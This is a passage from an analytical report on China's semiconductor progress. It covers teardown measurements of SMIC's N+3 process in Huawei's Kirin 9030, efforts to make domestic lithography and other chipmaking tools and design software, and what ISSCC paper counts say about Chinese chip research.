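TechInsights followed up with electron microscopy and materials analysis, described in *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026). It also reconstructed how SMIC makes the chip, including the full set of masks, for *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*. The firm sells these measurements to subscribers and makes only its conclusions public.

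The most detailed public numbers come from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut thin slices through the Kirin 9030 in two perpendicular directions and imaged them with a transmission electron microscope. They did the same to the MediaTek Helio G99, a budget phone chip that TSMC makes on N6. N6 is a useful comparison because it was also developed from a 7 nm process, but TSMC could use EUV for some of its layers.

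The measurements match the limits of DUV closely.

| Method | Finest practical pitch | Layers of N+3 at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Single exposure | about 80 nm | Metal layers 4 to 6 (80–82 nm) |
| Double patterning | about 40 nm | Metal layers 1 and 2 (38 and 40 nm) |
| Quadruple patterning | about 20 nm | Transistor fins (about 32 nm), metal layer 0 (32.5 nm) |

Ahmad and Wagner inferred the method from the pattern on the chip, because a microscope image cannot show which light a factory used. Quadruple patterning leaves small, regular differences in the width of neighbouring lines. In metal layer 0, the lowest layer of wiring, the lines alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm. The fins, the upright slivers of silicon through which the current flows, were harder to interpret because their spacing in the processor cores could have come from more than one method. Comparing them with the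 fins in a block of memory showed that a single set of mandrels at a pitch of 128 nm would explain the spacing in both.

An immersion scanner can easily print a pitch of 128 nm, so the formula would allow SMIC to make much finer fins and bottom wires by quadruple patterning. The obstacle is controlling the films, etches and cuts. But metal layers 1 and 2 are already at the limit of double patterning, and SMIC can hardly shrink them further without using quadruple patterning for them too.

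#### How SMIC reached the density of N6

Designers build logic from standard cells, small blocks of a fixed height that sit in rows. A cell's width depends on the gate pitch, the spacing of the gates that switch the transistors. N+3 and N6 both have a gate pitch of 57 nm, but the cells are 228 nm high on N+3 and 240 nm high on N6.

Ahmad and Wagner calculated density from these dimensions using a standard mix of two common cells, with a simple logic gate weighted at 60 percent and a larger storage cell at 40 percent. They got 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for SMIC's N+3 and 107.7 million for N6. N+3 is 5 percent denser entirely because its cells are shorter.

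SMIC shortened both dimensions by 9.5 percent from N+2, which makes a cell about 18 percent smaller. Part of this came from finer lines and part from rearranging the cell, which engineers call design-technology co-optimisation. SMIC used several such techniques at once:

- **Fewer fins.** Early transistors of this type had three or four fins each, and those on N+3 have two. The cell is shorter, but each transistor delivers less current.
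- **Contacts over the gate.** The wire that controls a gate normally lands to one side of the working part of the transistor. SMIC lands it directly on top, which saves height. TSMC did not do this on N6.
- **Narrower breaks between cells.** Neighbouring cells need a strip of insulation between them. Older processes gave it the width of two gates, and N+3 and N6 give it one. The transistors next to the strip then behave less predictably, and the design software has to account for that.
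- **More wires per gate.** Metal layer 1 has three lines for every two gates, where N6 has one for each. This makes it easier to connect a crowded cell but complicates both layout and patterning.

SMIC's individual transistors also compare well with those on N6. The fins on N+3 are taller and narrower, with a height about 9.5 times their width, compared with 7.8 times on N6, which gives the gate better control of the current. The process's difficulties show in the wiring, where the trenches for the lowest wires narrow towards the bottom much more than those in the layers above.

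Ahmad and Wagner found only one type of standard cell in the Kirin 9030, so Huawei seems to have had no choice of cells. TSMC gives N6 customers the option of a larger cell, with three fins per transistor, for parts of a chip where speed matters most.

#### How far to trust the numbers

SemiAnalysis took its measurements from a handful of cuts through features a few nanometres wide, so small differences between them mean little. For example, it measured the pitch of one wiring layer on N6 as 43 nm, when the true figure is probably 40 nm. The density figure is calculated for an ideal mix of cells, rather than counted from the transistors on the chip. SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest, as this was the first public report from its new teardown laboratory, which competes with TechInsights. However, TechInsights reached the same conclusion about the type of process.

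Huawei's own figure for the Kirin 9030 Pro is much higher, at 155 million transistors per square millimetre, according to TrendForce, which cites Chinese coverage of a Huawei paper. TechInsights' measurements show that N+3 has not overtaken TSMC's 5 nm process, although comparing Huawei's figure with SemiAnalysis's densities for other companies would suggest that it has. Huawei's figure is useful for comparing Huawei chips with each other, but not for ranking SMIC against TSMC.

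### Why a tighter pitch than Intel's does not make a better process

SemiAnalysis reported that the finest wires in the Kirin 9030, which SMIC makes, have a pitch of 32.5 nm. That is about 10 percent tighter than the 36 nm pitch in Panther Lake, a processor that Intel makes on its new 18A process.

On Ahmad and Wagner's figures, SMIC's N+3 process is 38 percent less dense than the densest version of Intel's 18A. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* wrongly reports a 10 percent lead in transistor density over Intel.

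These wires are short and run inside a single cell. On most chips the same layer also carries the power supply, and on N+3 the power wires are 55 nm across, more than twice as wide as the others. Intel moved the power supply to the back of the wafer, which leaves the whole front for signals and lets Intel fit more transistors into an area while keeping its wires further apart. Wider spacing is cheaper to print and allows thicker wires, which have less resistance. 18A can go down to a 32 nm pitch, but Intel used the looser pitch in Panther Lake because it built much of the chip from larger, faster cells.

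18A also uses gate-all-around transistors. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* cites these and the power supply on the back of the chip as reasons 18A suits both phones and data centres. The article still calls SMIC's density without EUV an "indisputable technological achievement", which seems fair. But Intel got much further than N6 without the tightly spaced wires that SMIC needed to reach it.

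### Speed and power

The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the best Android phone chips of three years earlier, and it lags further in power consumption than in speed. Its prime core, the fastest, draws 4.5 W. Apple's small efficiency core does 20 percent more integer work (the ordinary kind of computing) on 1 W, or more than five times as much per unit of energy.

SMIC's process is not the only reason Huawei's prime core is less efficient than Apple's cores. Apple uses newer TSMC processes, but it also has better core designs. Huawei also has to run its prime core hard to get acceptable speed, and a core becomes less efficient the harder it runs.

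A comparison with Apple's M1 of 2020, which TSMC made on its 5 nm process, is a fairer test of SMIC's process. The M1's fast core draws about the same 4.5 W as Huawei's and does 57 percent more integer work. Ahmad and Wagner found that it does 35 percent more in each clock cycle, which leaves about 16 percent from a faster clock. Work per cycle depends mostly on design, while the extra speed at equal power comes mostly from the process. The 16 percent probably understates TSMC's advantage, because a core that does more per cycle also tends to use more energy per cycle. A denser process can also raise work per cycle by giving designers more transistors to use in the core.

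Huawei's designers have done rather well by this measure. The prime core does about as much per cycle as a leading Arm design from 2021. The middle-sized cores do 17 percent more per cycle than those in the Kirin 9020 at the same or a lower clock speed, so the gain comes from their design. But their power consumption rose even faster, making them 7 percent less efficient at integer work, while the smallest cores became 45 percent more efficient. Neither the middle-sized nor the smallest cores could hold their advertised top speed in tests, which suggests problems with heat, power or stability.

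SMIC's N+3 process mainly let Huawei fit more circuitry on a die of almost the same size. The middle cores shrank by about 22 percent, and Huawei added a fourth one and increased the graphics units from four to six. Graphics performance rose by 70 percent in one test, nearly all of it from the extra units and a slightly faster clock. The best current phone chips are still at least 2.4 times as fast in that test.

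The Kirin 9050 Pro also helps separate the effects of process and design, because Huawei appears to have kept N+3 for the computing die. Huawei says the new chip's fast core uses 41 percent less power than the old one at the same performance, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026). According to TechSoda, Huawei's earlier paper gives a drop in voltage from 1.1 to 0.9 V. Switching power rises with the square of the voltage, so the lower voltage alone would cut it by about 33 percent. Huawei attributes the improvement to LogicFolding.

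These are Huawei's measurements of its own chip. If independent tests confirm them, much of the Kirin 9030's high power use was due to its flat layout, and less to SMIC's process than it seemed. The research firm Bernstein, quoted by IT之家, estimates that the new chip narrows Huawei's gap with Apple in mobile chips from about four years to three.

### In what sense "5 nm" is true

People often call N+3 a 5 nm or "5 nm-class" process. Whether they are right depends on what they mean.

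Claims that SMIC's N+3 matches TSMC's N5 are wrong if they refer to density. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison, N5 has about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, and N+3 has a little over 80 percent of that density.

SMIC has borrowed layout techniques from newer processes to get more out of 7 nm equipment. Its N+3 process has three wires for every two gates, the arrangement TSMC used in its N5 family, and places contacts over the gate, a step beyond TSMC's N6.

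The 5 nm label can be accurate as a description of a finished chip's speed. In one graphics test, the Kirin 9030 Pro scored slightly higher than Apple's A16 and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1, both of which TSMC made on improved versions of its 5 nm process. Xie probably means this kind of result when he speaks of 5 nm performance. But Huawei can reach a given speed by using more chip area or more power, and both raise costs for buyers of phones or servers.

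On power the label fails again, as the comparison with the M1 shows.

Some estimates of SMIC's older process, N+2, are also too generous. Bùi equates it with TSMC's N6 and places N+3 slightly above the 6 nm class. The dimensions SemiAnalysis reports are a better guide because they come from direct measurement. By those dimensions, an N+2 cell is about 16 percent larger than an N6 cell, and N+3 matches N6. N+3 is best described as a 7 nm-class process with the density of N6.

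### What could follow N+3

Ahmad and Wagner also projected how SMIC might continue without EUV. Here, N+4 and N+5 refer to their projected processes, neither of which SMIC has announced.

| | N6 (measured) | N+3 (measured) | N+4 (estimate) | N+5 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm | 54 nm | 53 nm |
| Cell height | 240 nm | 228 nm | 198 nm | 170 nm |
| Density (MTr/mm²) | 107.7 | 113.4 | 137.8 | 163.6 |
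| Comparable process | – | TSMC N6 | TSMC N5 | Intel 18A, larger cells |

For N+4, SMIC would narrow the insulation between the two types of transistor in each cell, as Intel and TSMC have both done, and remove one of the five lines of wiring that cross the cell. The shorter cell would force metal layer 2 down to a pitch of about 35 nm, which is too fine for double patterning, so that layer would need quadruple patterning. Metal layer 1 would need it too, unless SMIC went back to one wire per gate and accepted more awkward layouts. There is a precedent for the gate pitch, since Intel has reached about 54 nm without EUV.

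N+5 would require a bigger change. SMIC would have to move the power supply and some of the transistors' contacts to the back of the wafer, as Intel has done with its power supply. The wires on the front could then be spaced slightly farther apart. But SMIC would need to learn to thin the wafer, line up patterns on its two sides and lay metal on the back. The result is expected to cost far more than a leading process of similar density.

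Both densities, 137.8 and 163.6, come from scaling 113.4 by the smaller cell height and gate pitch. The calculation shows that cells of that size would be dense enough, but not whether SMIC could make them at a tolerable yield. Each change for N+4 looks feasible alone, but SMIC would have to make them all work on the same wafer. Ahmad and Wagner think this would be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3 and would probably take longer.

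That step took a little over two years. At the same pace, N+4 would reach phones around the start of 2028, or later if it is as difficult as described. Huawei was selling phones with TSMC-made chips of that density in 2020.

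## Whether China can replace foreign chipmaking tools and design software

SMIC makes its most advanced chips on imported scanners, and Chinese companies cannot yet supply a replacement. A state-owned company has started to deliver immersion scanners, which chipmakers still have to test, and a Chinese EUV prototype has produced light but no chips. Chinese companies make good substitutes for many of the other machines in a chip factory. Chinese design software is adequate for older chips and covers some of the work on newer ones.

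### Progress by type of machine

Chinese chip factories bought 35 percent of their equipment from Chinese toolmakers in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, according to industry association figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. That exceeded the government's 30 percent target, but the share varies widely by type of machine.

| Machine | Foreign leader | Chinese makers | Chinese share, 2025 | Best evidence of use in production |
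|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | Lam Research (US) | AMEC, Naura | over 40% | AMEC reports growing shipments for advanced logic and memory |
| Deposition | Applied Materials (US) | Naura, Piotech | over 40% | Large sales to Chinese factories |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA (US) | Skyverse, SiCarrier | 25% | Sales, mostly without details of their use |
| Ion implantation | Applied Materials (US) | CETC, Kingstone | no figure | CETC claims to cover every step at 28 nm |
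| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | SMEE, Aishengna | 18% | SMEE reports dry scanners on production lines |

The evidence that China can replace foreign tools is strongest in etching. AMEC's revenue rose 35 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai's *China's AMEC to Invest USD520 Million to Boost Chip Equipment Capacity* (2026). Its profit quadrupled, although a third of that profit came from a one-off sale of assets. AMEC also told China Daily, in *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026), that factories had installed more than 8,800 of its process chambers on over 220 production lines. These are company figures, and one machine can hold several chambers. But customers who keep buying a machine presumably find that it works, so sales are better evidence than a model shown at a trade fair.

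The lack of EUV machines, which China cannot make, has probably helped AMEC and Naura. Without EUV, chipmakers rely more on multi-patterning, which requires extra deposition and etching, the steps for which China makes its best tools. Naura's revenue in the first three quarters of 2025 was more than four times its revenue for all of 2020.

Memory makers can replace more of their foreign tools than logic makers can. YMTC's flash memory gains capacity by stacking more layers, which depends more on etching and deposition than on very fine lithography. American suppliers once provided about half of YMTC's equipment, but the company is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

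Inspection machines are harder to replace because they must find defects a few nanometres across quickly enough to keep up with production. Without good ones, a factory struggles to work out why its yield has fallen. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen company with close links to Huawei, showed about 30 tools of several types at a trade fair in March 2025, but a trade-fair display is not evidence of how well they work on a production line.

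Ion implanters fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. CETC, a state-owned electronics group, claimed in 2021 that its implanters covered all the implantation steps in the 28 nm process, which is several generations behind N+3.

Chinese toolmakers remain small in the world market because they sell mainly at home. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that their share of the deposition market rose from 2 to 7 percent over five years. Since the end of 2025 the government has required factories to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, so future gains in domestic share will partly reflect compliance with the rule. In March 2026 a group of senior figures, including a co-founder of SMIC and the head of Naura, called the Chinese tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for consolidation.

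### What SMEE's dry scanners can do

Most of the 18 percent share in lithography comes from machines for older chips and for packaging. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) wants to sell more scanners for the main stage of chipmaking. In November 2026 it exhibited a model of a new dry lithography platform at an import fair in Shanghai.

SMEE claims that several of its machines have run for long periods at leading Chinese logic and memory factories, according to Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*. The company says these machines have been used on more than 10 million wafers and are in working order over 92 percent of the time. It rates their image quality as equal to that of foreign machines of the same type, but says only that it is "rapidly closing in" on them in alignment and speed. HK01's *國產化率破90%突破封鎖 新一代光刻機步入量產 關鍵部件全自主* reports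 that over 90 percent of the key parts are Chinese.

No independent test supports these numbers, but they are plausible and fairly modest. A scanner that exposes 150 wafers an hour and runs 92 percent of the time handles about 1.2 million a year. If SMEE counts every pass through a machine, eight scanners could reach 10 million in about a year. If accurate, the numbers would still mark a big change for SMEE. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, the company had previously sold only its simplest scanners for any length of time and had withdrawn an earlier model of the more advanced type for lack of demand.

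The new platform is for light at two wavelengths, 365 nm (the i-line of a mercury lamp) and 248 nm (a krypton fluoride, or KrF, laser). With the best possible dry lens and a k1 of 0.28, a KrF scanner can print a pitch as small as about 150 nm, compared with 80 nm for SMIC's immersion scanners.

Multi-patterning cannot make up the difference in practice. Quadruple patterning could give lines fine enough for a 7 nm-class chip, but the scanner would still have to place the cuts in those lines to within about 10 nm. In December 2025, SMEE won a government contract for a KrF scanner with an alignment error, or overlay, of 15 nm, compared with 2.5 nm for ASML's best immersion scanner.

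Turning a dry scanner into an immersion scanner requires redesigning the lens as well as adding water. The water must stay free of bubbles while the wafer moves quickly back and forth beneath it, and it must not leave drops behind, because any drop can ruin the pattern.

Dry scanners are still useful in advanced factories because a 7 nm-class chip has many coarse layers, including its upper wiring and the masks for ion implantation. A factory that uses SMEE's machines for those layers can save its ASML scanners for the fine ones. Xiang Ligang similarly told Global Times that the most important thing about the machine is that it is already in mass production.

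### Immersion scanners on trial

A different Chinese machine is meant to replace ASML's immersion scanners. According to TrendForce's summary of a September 2025 Financial Times report, SMIC was testing the machine, which comes from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up affiliated with SiCarrier. It can print 28 nm-class features in one exposure and should be able to make 7 nm-class chips with multi-patterning. The Financial Times compared it to an ASML model from about 2008. SMIC hoped to use it in production from 2027.

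The project then moved to a larger company. In July 2026 Reuters identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, in a report carried by The Standard, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). Two state-owned shareholders founded Aishengna in 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in capital, and it has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. It planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. It had delivered the first five by 30 July, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

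The press called this mass production, but ASML delivers about 130 immersion scanners a year. The Chinese customers will first use their machines for testing. Aishengna has not published the machine's speed or overlay accuracy, and Reuters' source said the machine was still far from matching ASML's competing models.

It also relies on foreign parts, including some critical components from Japan. Delays at Chinese suppliers held down output in 2026. The most awkward dependence is on the lenses. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Financial Times found the machine uses lenses that Zeiss, the German optics company, sells only to ASML. If that is right, Aishengna must be getting them from old ASML machines or through middlemen, and neither source seems likely to support 20 new scanners a year.

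Testing can take years because many faults show up only after thousands of wafers. Engineers from the factory and the toolmaker have to work out together whether the scanner or another step caused a bad wafer. Chinese chipmakers used to avoid this work. In 2023 one semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". SMIC's trial suggests that the export controls and pressure from Huawei have changed this.

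Forecasts differ partly because they cover different events. UBS, an investment bank, expects China to produce immersion scanners in volume within two to five years. AI Futures Project, which forecasts developments in AI, expects Chinese scanners to make 7 nm chips on a large commercial scale in the mid-2030s. It judges Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to be roughly where ASML was in 2007. ASML took eight more years to ship a scanner capable of 7 nm production, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production three years after that. At the same pace, China would ship such a scanner in 2033 and begin commercial production with it in 2036.

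This method relies on the history of a single company, and Aishengna has advantages that ASML lacked. It knows which designs worked, can take ASML's machines apart, and has guaranteed customers, but its suppliers are weaker. I'd put more weight on the order of events than on the exact year. Chinese scanners will probably take over 28 nm work well before they can replace ASML's on SMIC's finest layers.

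### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret government project had completed a prototype EUV lithography machine in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines, and Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor. It generated EUV light but had not made a working chip, according to two people with knowledge of the project.

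No public report since then has shown it making one. Richard Yu of Huawei confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Langdao Silex, a start-up, exhibited a light source in Shanghai without switching it on. Another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November to develop one, which its founder thinks is already good enough for inspecting chips and testing resists, according to iXBT, a Russian technology site.

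A light source is only one part of a scanner, and a production machine has to solve several other problems at the same time.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so an EUV lithography machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70 percent of the light, so about 2 percent is left after 11 reflections, a typical number between the source and the wafer. Any unevenness in a mirror also distorts the pattern. Zeiss takes months to make the mirrors for ASML, and Reuters' sources named optics as the main reason China's prototype lags behind.

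A low-power EUV light source slows each exposure, so the factory gets fewer wafers from a very expensive machine. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 W. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 W, and Langdao claims 15 W. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, Langdao appears to measure its light at the plasma that emits it, whereas ASML measures what is left after a mirror has collected it. The real gap between Langdao and ASML is therefore larger than the difference between 15 W and 600 W.

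**Uptime.** ASML's light source fires a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. The tin splashes and gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light. EUVIC tries to protect its mirrors with a flow of hydrogen and a film of carbon nanotubes. Langdao says its source can run for over 100 hours. That would be impressive for a prototype, but it is only about four days.

Alignment is a separate problem from building a working light source. A lithography machine must move the mask and the wafer at high speed in precise sync, and it must place each layer within a few nanometres of the one below.

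An EUV scanner has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. The Shenzhen team has used parts from old ASML machines and restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Salvaged parts can supply one prototype, but producing a series of machines requires new parts of consistent quality. Chip factories would also need EUV resists, which Chinese firms have barely begun to develop.

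The Chinese government wants its EUV prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. UBS considers a Chinese EUV tool unlikely within a decade, and AI Futures Project expects large-scale commercial use in the late 2030s at the earliest. That forecast would still be compatible with the prototype producing a few working chips in 2030. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, but its customers did not sell chips made with EUV until 2019.

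Chinese announcements about lithography warrant particular caution. An SMEE shareholder posted an announcement of a 28 nm scanner in 2023 and promptly deleted it, and reports that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV in 2025 were never confirmed. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* argues that state funding produces many overlapping projects, some of which survive because of political support.

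### Imported machines and their upkeep

Until Chinese scanners are ready, 7 nm production depends on machines Chinese factories have already bought. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project.

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, found that Chinese companies were "aggressively acquiring" advanced DUV machines that export rules barred only certain firms from buying, and that some unrestricted companies had acted as substitutes for restricted ones. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of revenue from Chinese state-owned companies more than doubled at each foreign toolmaker the report examined.

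China spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024. Goldman Sachs forecasts $44.3 billion for 2026 and $60.7 billion for 2028. If Chinese toolmakers kept their 2025 share, about $29 billion of the 2026 spending would go to foreign companies.

China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, and to 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The likely causes are export controls, earlier stockpiling and strong demand from other countries. There are too few Chinese scanners to explain the fall.

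The installed scanners are also a weakness, because many still depend on ASML's servicing, which the MATCH Act would cut off at SMIC's factories. Chinese factories have prepared by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market, according to Tom's Hardware.

China is also training people to understand the machines. Reuters described a team of about 100 recent graduates who take apart and reassemble components from DUV and EUV scanners while a camera films each desk, and who earn a bonus when they succeed. The work is meant to help China copy the machines, but the same skills would help engineers repair them. A ban on servicing would therefore probably reduce SMIC's output and yield gradually, as parts failed faster than engineers could replace them.

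### Design software

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, the American-based software arm of Germany's Siemens, held more than 70 percent of China's market for chip design software, according to the state news agency Xinhua. In late May 2025 the US Commerce Department told the three companies that they needed licences to sell to China. It lifted the requirement in early July as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to ease its restrictions on rare earths.

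Six weeks was too short to do much damage, because software does not wear out as a scanner does and engineers can often keep using a version they already have. That version becomes outdated as new manufacturing processes are introduced. Each process has its own limits on how close wires may be and its own transistor behavior, and the foundry and the software company have to build both into the tools together. A customer cut off from updates can finish its current chip but will have more trouble with the next one.

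The reversal did not help Huawei much, since it was still on the Entity List. Xu Zhijun said in 2023 that Huawei and Chinese partners had developed design tools for chips at 14 nm and above and would finish testing them that year. Huawei has since released several 7 nm-class chips, but a teardown cannot reveal whether it designed them with its own software, a partner's or an old American version.

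Empyrean, the largest Chinese supplier of chip design software, is strongest in tools for analogue circuits and display panels. Designing a large digital chip requires a series of layout and checking programs, and an error that the last check misses can waste months of production. American companies have refined these programs on thousands of designs at TSMC and other leading foundries, while Chinese companies have far fewer advanced designs to learn from. Qiyunfang, a SiCarrier subsidiary, released two design programs in October 2025, but they were for circuit boards, which are much simpler than chips.

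The Kirin 9030 may show one effect of this gap. It uses only one type of standard cell, which Ahmad and Wagner think probably reflects SMIC's small customer base and the limits of Chinese design software. Their evidence is indirect, because Huawei could also have chosen one type to save effort. The United States has also restricted software for designing gate-all-around transistors since 2022. These restrictions will matter more if SMIC starts making such transistors.

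### What would count as independence

In a 2026 article that AI Futures Project discusses, several leading Chinese chip scientists and executives called for a secure 28 nm supply chain, stable production at 14 nm, and trial operation of a 7 nm line with only Chinese equipment. The government had not necessarily adopted these targets, but they are a useful test of progress and put the steps in a sensible order.

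A test of whether China can replace foreign tools would have to cover parts and materials as well as machines. A production line using a scanner assembled in Shanghai with Zeiss lenses would still depend on Germany, and Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for krypton fluoride and argon fluoride (193 nm) photoresists. The line would also need to run for months at an acceptable yield without foreign engineers.

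The first sign that China can replace foreign scanners would be ordinary chips made for customers with an Aishengna scanner, along with evidence of the machine's speed and yield. Repeat orders from SMIC would be especially convincing, because SMIC knows how the machine compares with the ASML scanners beside it.

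## Whether Chinese research is weak, and whether it reaches the factory

Chinese chip research is strong by most published measures. Chinese institutions publish more papers on chip design and fabrication than those of any other country, and they have led the best-known circuit design conference for several years. China is weaker at turning good laboratory results into mass-produced chips. It also spends a small share of its research money on basic science, which supports some scientists' complaint that the foundations are weak, even though the paper counts seem to contradict it.

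### Basic research, applied research and process development

Government statisticians sort research and development by its aim. Basic research is done to gain new knowledge without a particular use in mind, such as measuring how electrons move through a sheet of material a few atoms thick. Applied research has a practical goal, such as building a memory cell from that sheet and showing that the cell keeps its data. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to create or improve a product or a way of making one.

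Much of the development work in chipmaking is process development. SMIC's engineers had to adjust the films, etches and cuts of N+3 until billions of transistor fins came out nearly alike across a wafer and from one wafer to the next. Little of this work appears in journals, because foundries treat their recipes as trade secrets. A country can therefore publish a lot of chip research and still struggle to make chips.

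China spent about 250 billion yuan (roughly $35 billion) on basic research in 2024, or 6.9 percent of its total spending on research and development, according to its National Bureau of Statistics. That share has risen from about 5 percent in 2015, and the five-year plan for 2021–2025 set a target of 8 percent. In the United States the share is about 15 percent, according to the federal National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. Both countries' figures cover every field of research, so they are only a rough guide to spending on chip research.

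Devoting a small share of research spending to basic research can be sensible for a country that is catching up, because its engineers can read other countries' basic research for almost nothing and money spent on engineering pays off sooner. The Chinese writers who want more basic research worry that once China has caught up, it will face problems that no published research has solved.

### What ISSCC papers measure

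Chinese commentators most often cite the number of Chinese papers at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), an annual meeting in San Francisco that journalists call the Olympics of chip design. As late as 2015, the conference accepted 10 to 30 Chinese papers a year. It accepted 92 for 2025, according to a briefing by Choi Jae-hyuk, a Seoul professor on its programme committee, reported in Dong-Ilbo's *세계 최고 권위 반도체 학회 'ISSCC' 두 달 앞으로* (2024).

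For 2026, the conference accepted 96 papers from China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and 50 from the United States. Sun Yin, a researcher at a Zhejiang University institute, celebrated the result in the Chinese edition of Global Times as a fourth consecutive win. Chuang and Hsiao give the same Chinese total in *China submits 96 papers to top chip design conference*. China's share was about 37 percent of the 257 papers accepted from 1,025 submissions. Those two totals come from announcements by Southeast University (2025) and SUSTech (2025), two Chinese universities with papers on the programme.

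The share may have jumped again. Pravda.ru, a Russian news site, reports that 124 of the 274 papers accepted for February 2027 are Chinese, or 45 percent, though this needs confirmation from the organisers.

The papers are good. Choi said reviewers do not see the authors' names, institutions or nationalities, which makes favouritism an unlikely explanation for China's rise. At the same briefing, Min Byung-wook of Yonsei University said many Chinese papers used to come from star professors who had moved from the United States, but many now come from Chinese professors whose names he doesn't know, and the standard is high.

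But ISSCC is a conference about circuits. In their call for papers, *Topics of Interest*, the organisers ask for outstanding innovation, such as a new circuit design, or significance, such as use in a high-volume product. A designer can demonstrate a new circuit on an old process. The Institute of Semiconductors in Beijing had two papers at ISSCC 2026, using 28 nm and 40 nm processes, according to the *Institute of Semiconductors* page of isscc-kb, an unofficial index. The index's *ISSCC 2026* page lists another 28 nm paper, with co-authors from Peking University and the phone maker Xiaomi.

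University groups everywhere use old processes to save money, so these processes are not a sign that Chinese research is backward. Taiwanese universities, which have TSMC nearby, also presented work on 28, 22 and 16 nm processes in 2026, according to 楊 (2025), *國際固態電路研討會 台灣11篇論文入選展半導體研發優勢*. The number of papers a country has at ISSCC has little to do with whether it can make the finest transistors. Taiwan has only 10 papers at ISSCC 2027, according to UDN's *2027 ISSCC台灣10篇論文入選 一半由台積電與聯發科貢獻* (2026), but it is still ahead of China in manufacturing.

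Funding for prototypes has also contributed to China's lead. An ISSCC paper normally needs measurements from a working chip, and fabricating even a small one can cost a university more than the salaries of the students who designed it. Choi said the Chinese government pays to fabricate university designs. Peking University went from 4 papers to 15 in one year after it hired professors and received more funding. It then had more first-authored papers than any other institution, according to the university's *PKU crowned with laurels at ISSCC 2025* (2025). This is an achievement of policy and has trained many circuit designers, but it does less for the people who run factories.

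### University papers and company papers

Company papers are usually better evidence about manufacturing. At ISSCC 2025, TSMC and Intel described memory cells on their newest processes, 2 nm and 18A. A year later, Samsung presented a paper on a 12-layer stack of HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory, which it intended to sell for use in Nvidia's Rubin accelerators later that year (김, 2026, *삼성·SK, 차세대 메모리 들고 '반도체 올림픽' 출격*).

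Most of the Chinese institutions Sun names are universities, and Tsinghua alone had 18 papers in 2026. In Taiwan, universities and companies have five papers each for 2027. But Chinese companies have had papers at seven conferences in a row, and their work for 2027 is closer to a product than a typical university circuit is.

Huawei has four papers in the draft programme for ISSCC 2027, a chip conference, according to ITHome's *华为将在 ISSCC 2027 展示五层混合键合 HBM、逻辑芯片 3D 堆叠等先进技术* (2026). They cover a phone chip with LogicFolding, power delivery for AI processors, high-speed links and a custom HBM design. The memory maker CXMT will present a DDR5 chip, a kind of DRAM for computers and servers, and an interface for LPDDR6, the next generation of phone memory. The interface is listed at 17.6 gigabits a second per pin, compared with 14.4 for the LPDDR6 that SK Hynix presented in 2026. Presenting a faster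 interface at a conference does not show that CXMT can ship the memory in volume.

Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026) wrote in *ISSCC 2026* that the conference's findings had been "hit or miss" in their effect on industry in earlier years, but they thought 2026 was different.

The International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM) and the Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits are closer to manufacturing, since both include papers on transistors and the processes used to make them. The organisers' summary of the 2026 meeting, VLSI Symposium's *2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits 하이라이트* (2026), opens with Samsung, which stacked the two types of transistor that logic circuits need on top of each other. A strong Chinese showing at these meetings would be more relevant to SMIC's future than another win at ISSCC. But a group can publish there after making a few good transistors on a few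 wafers, while a foundry has to make billions on each wafer.

### Half the most-cited papers

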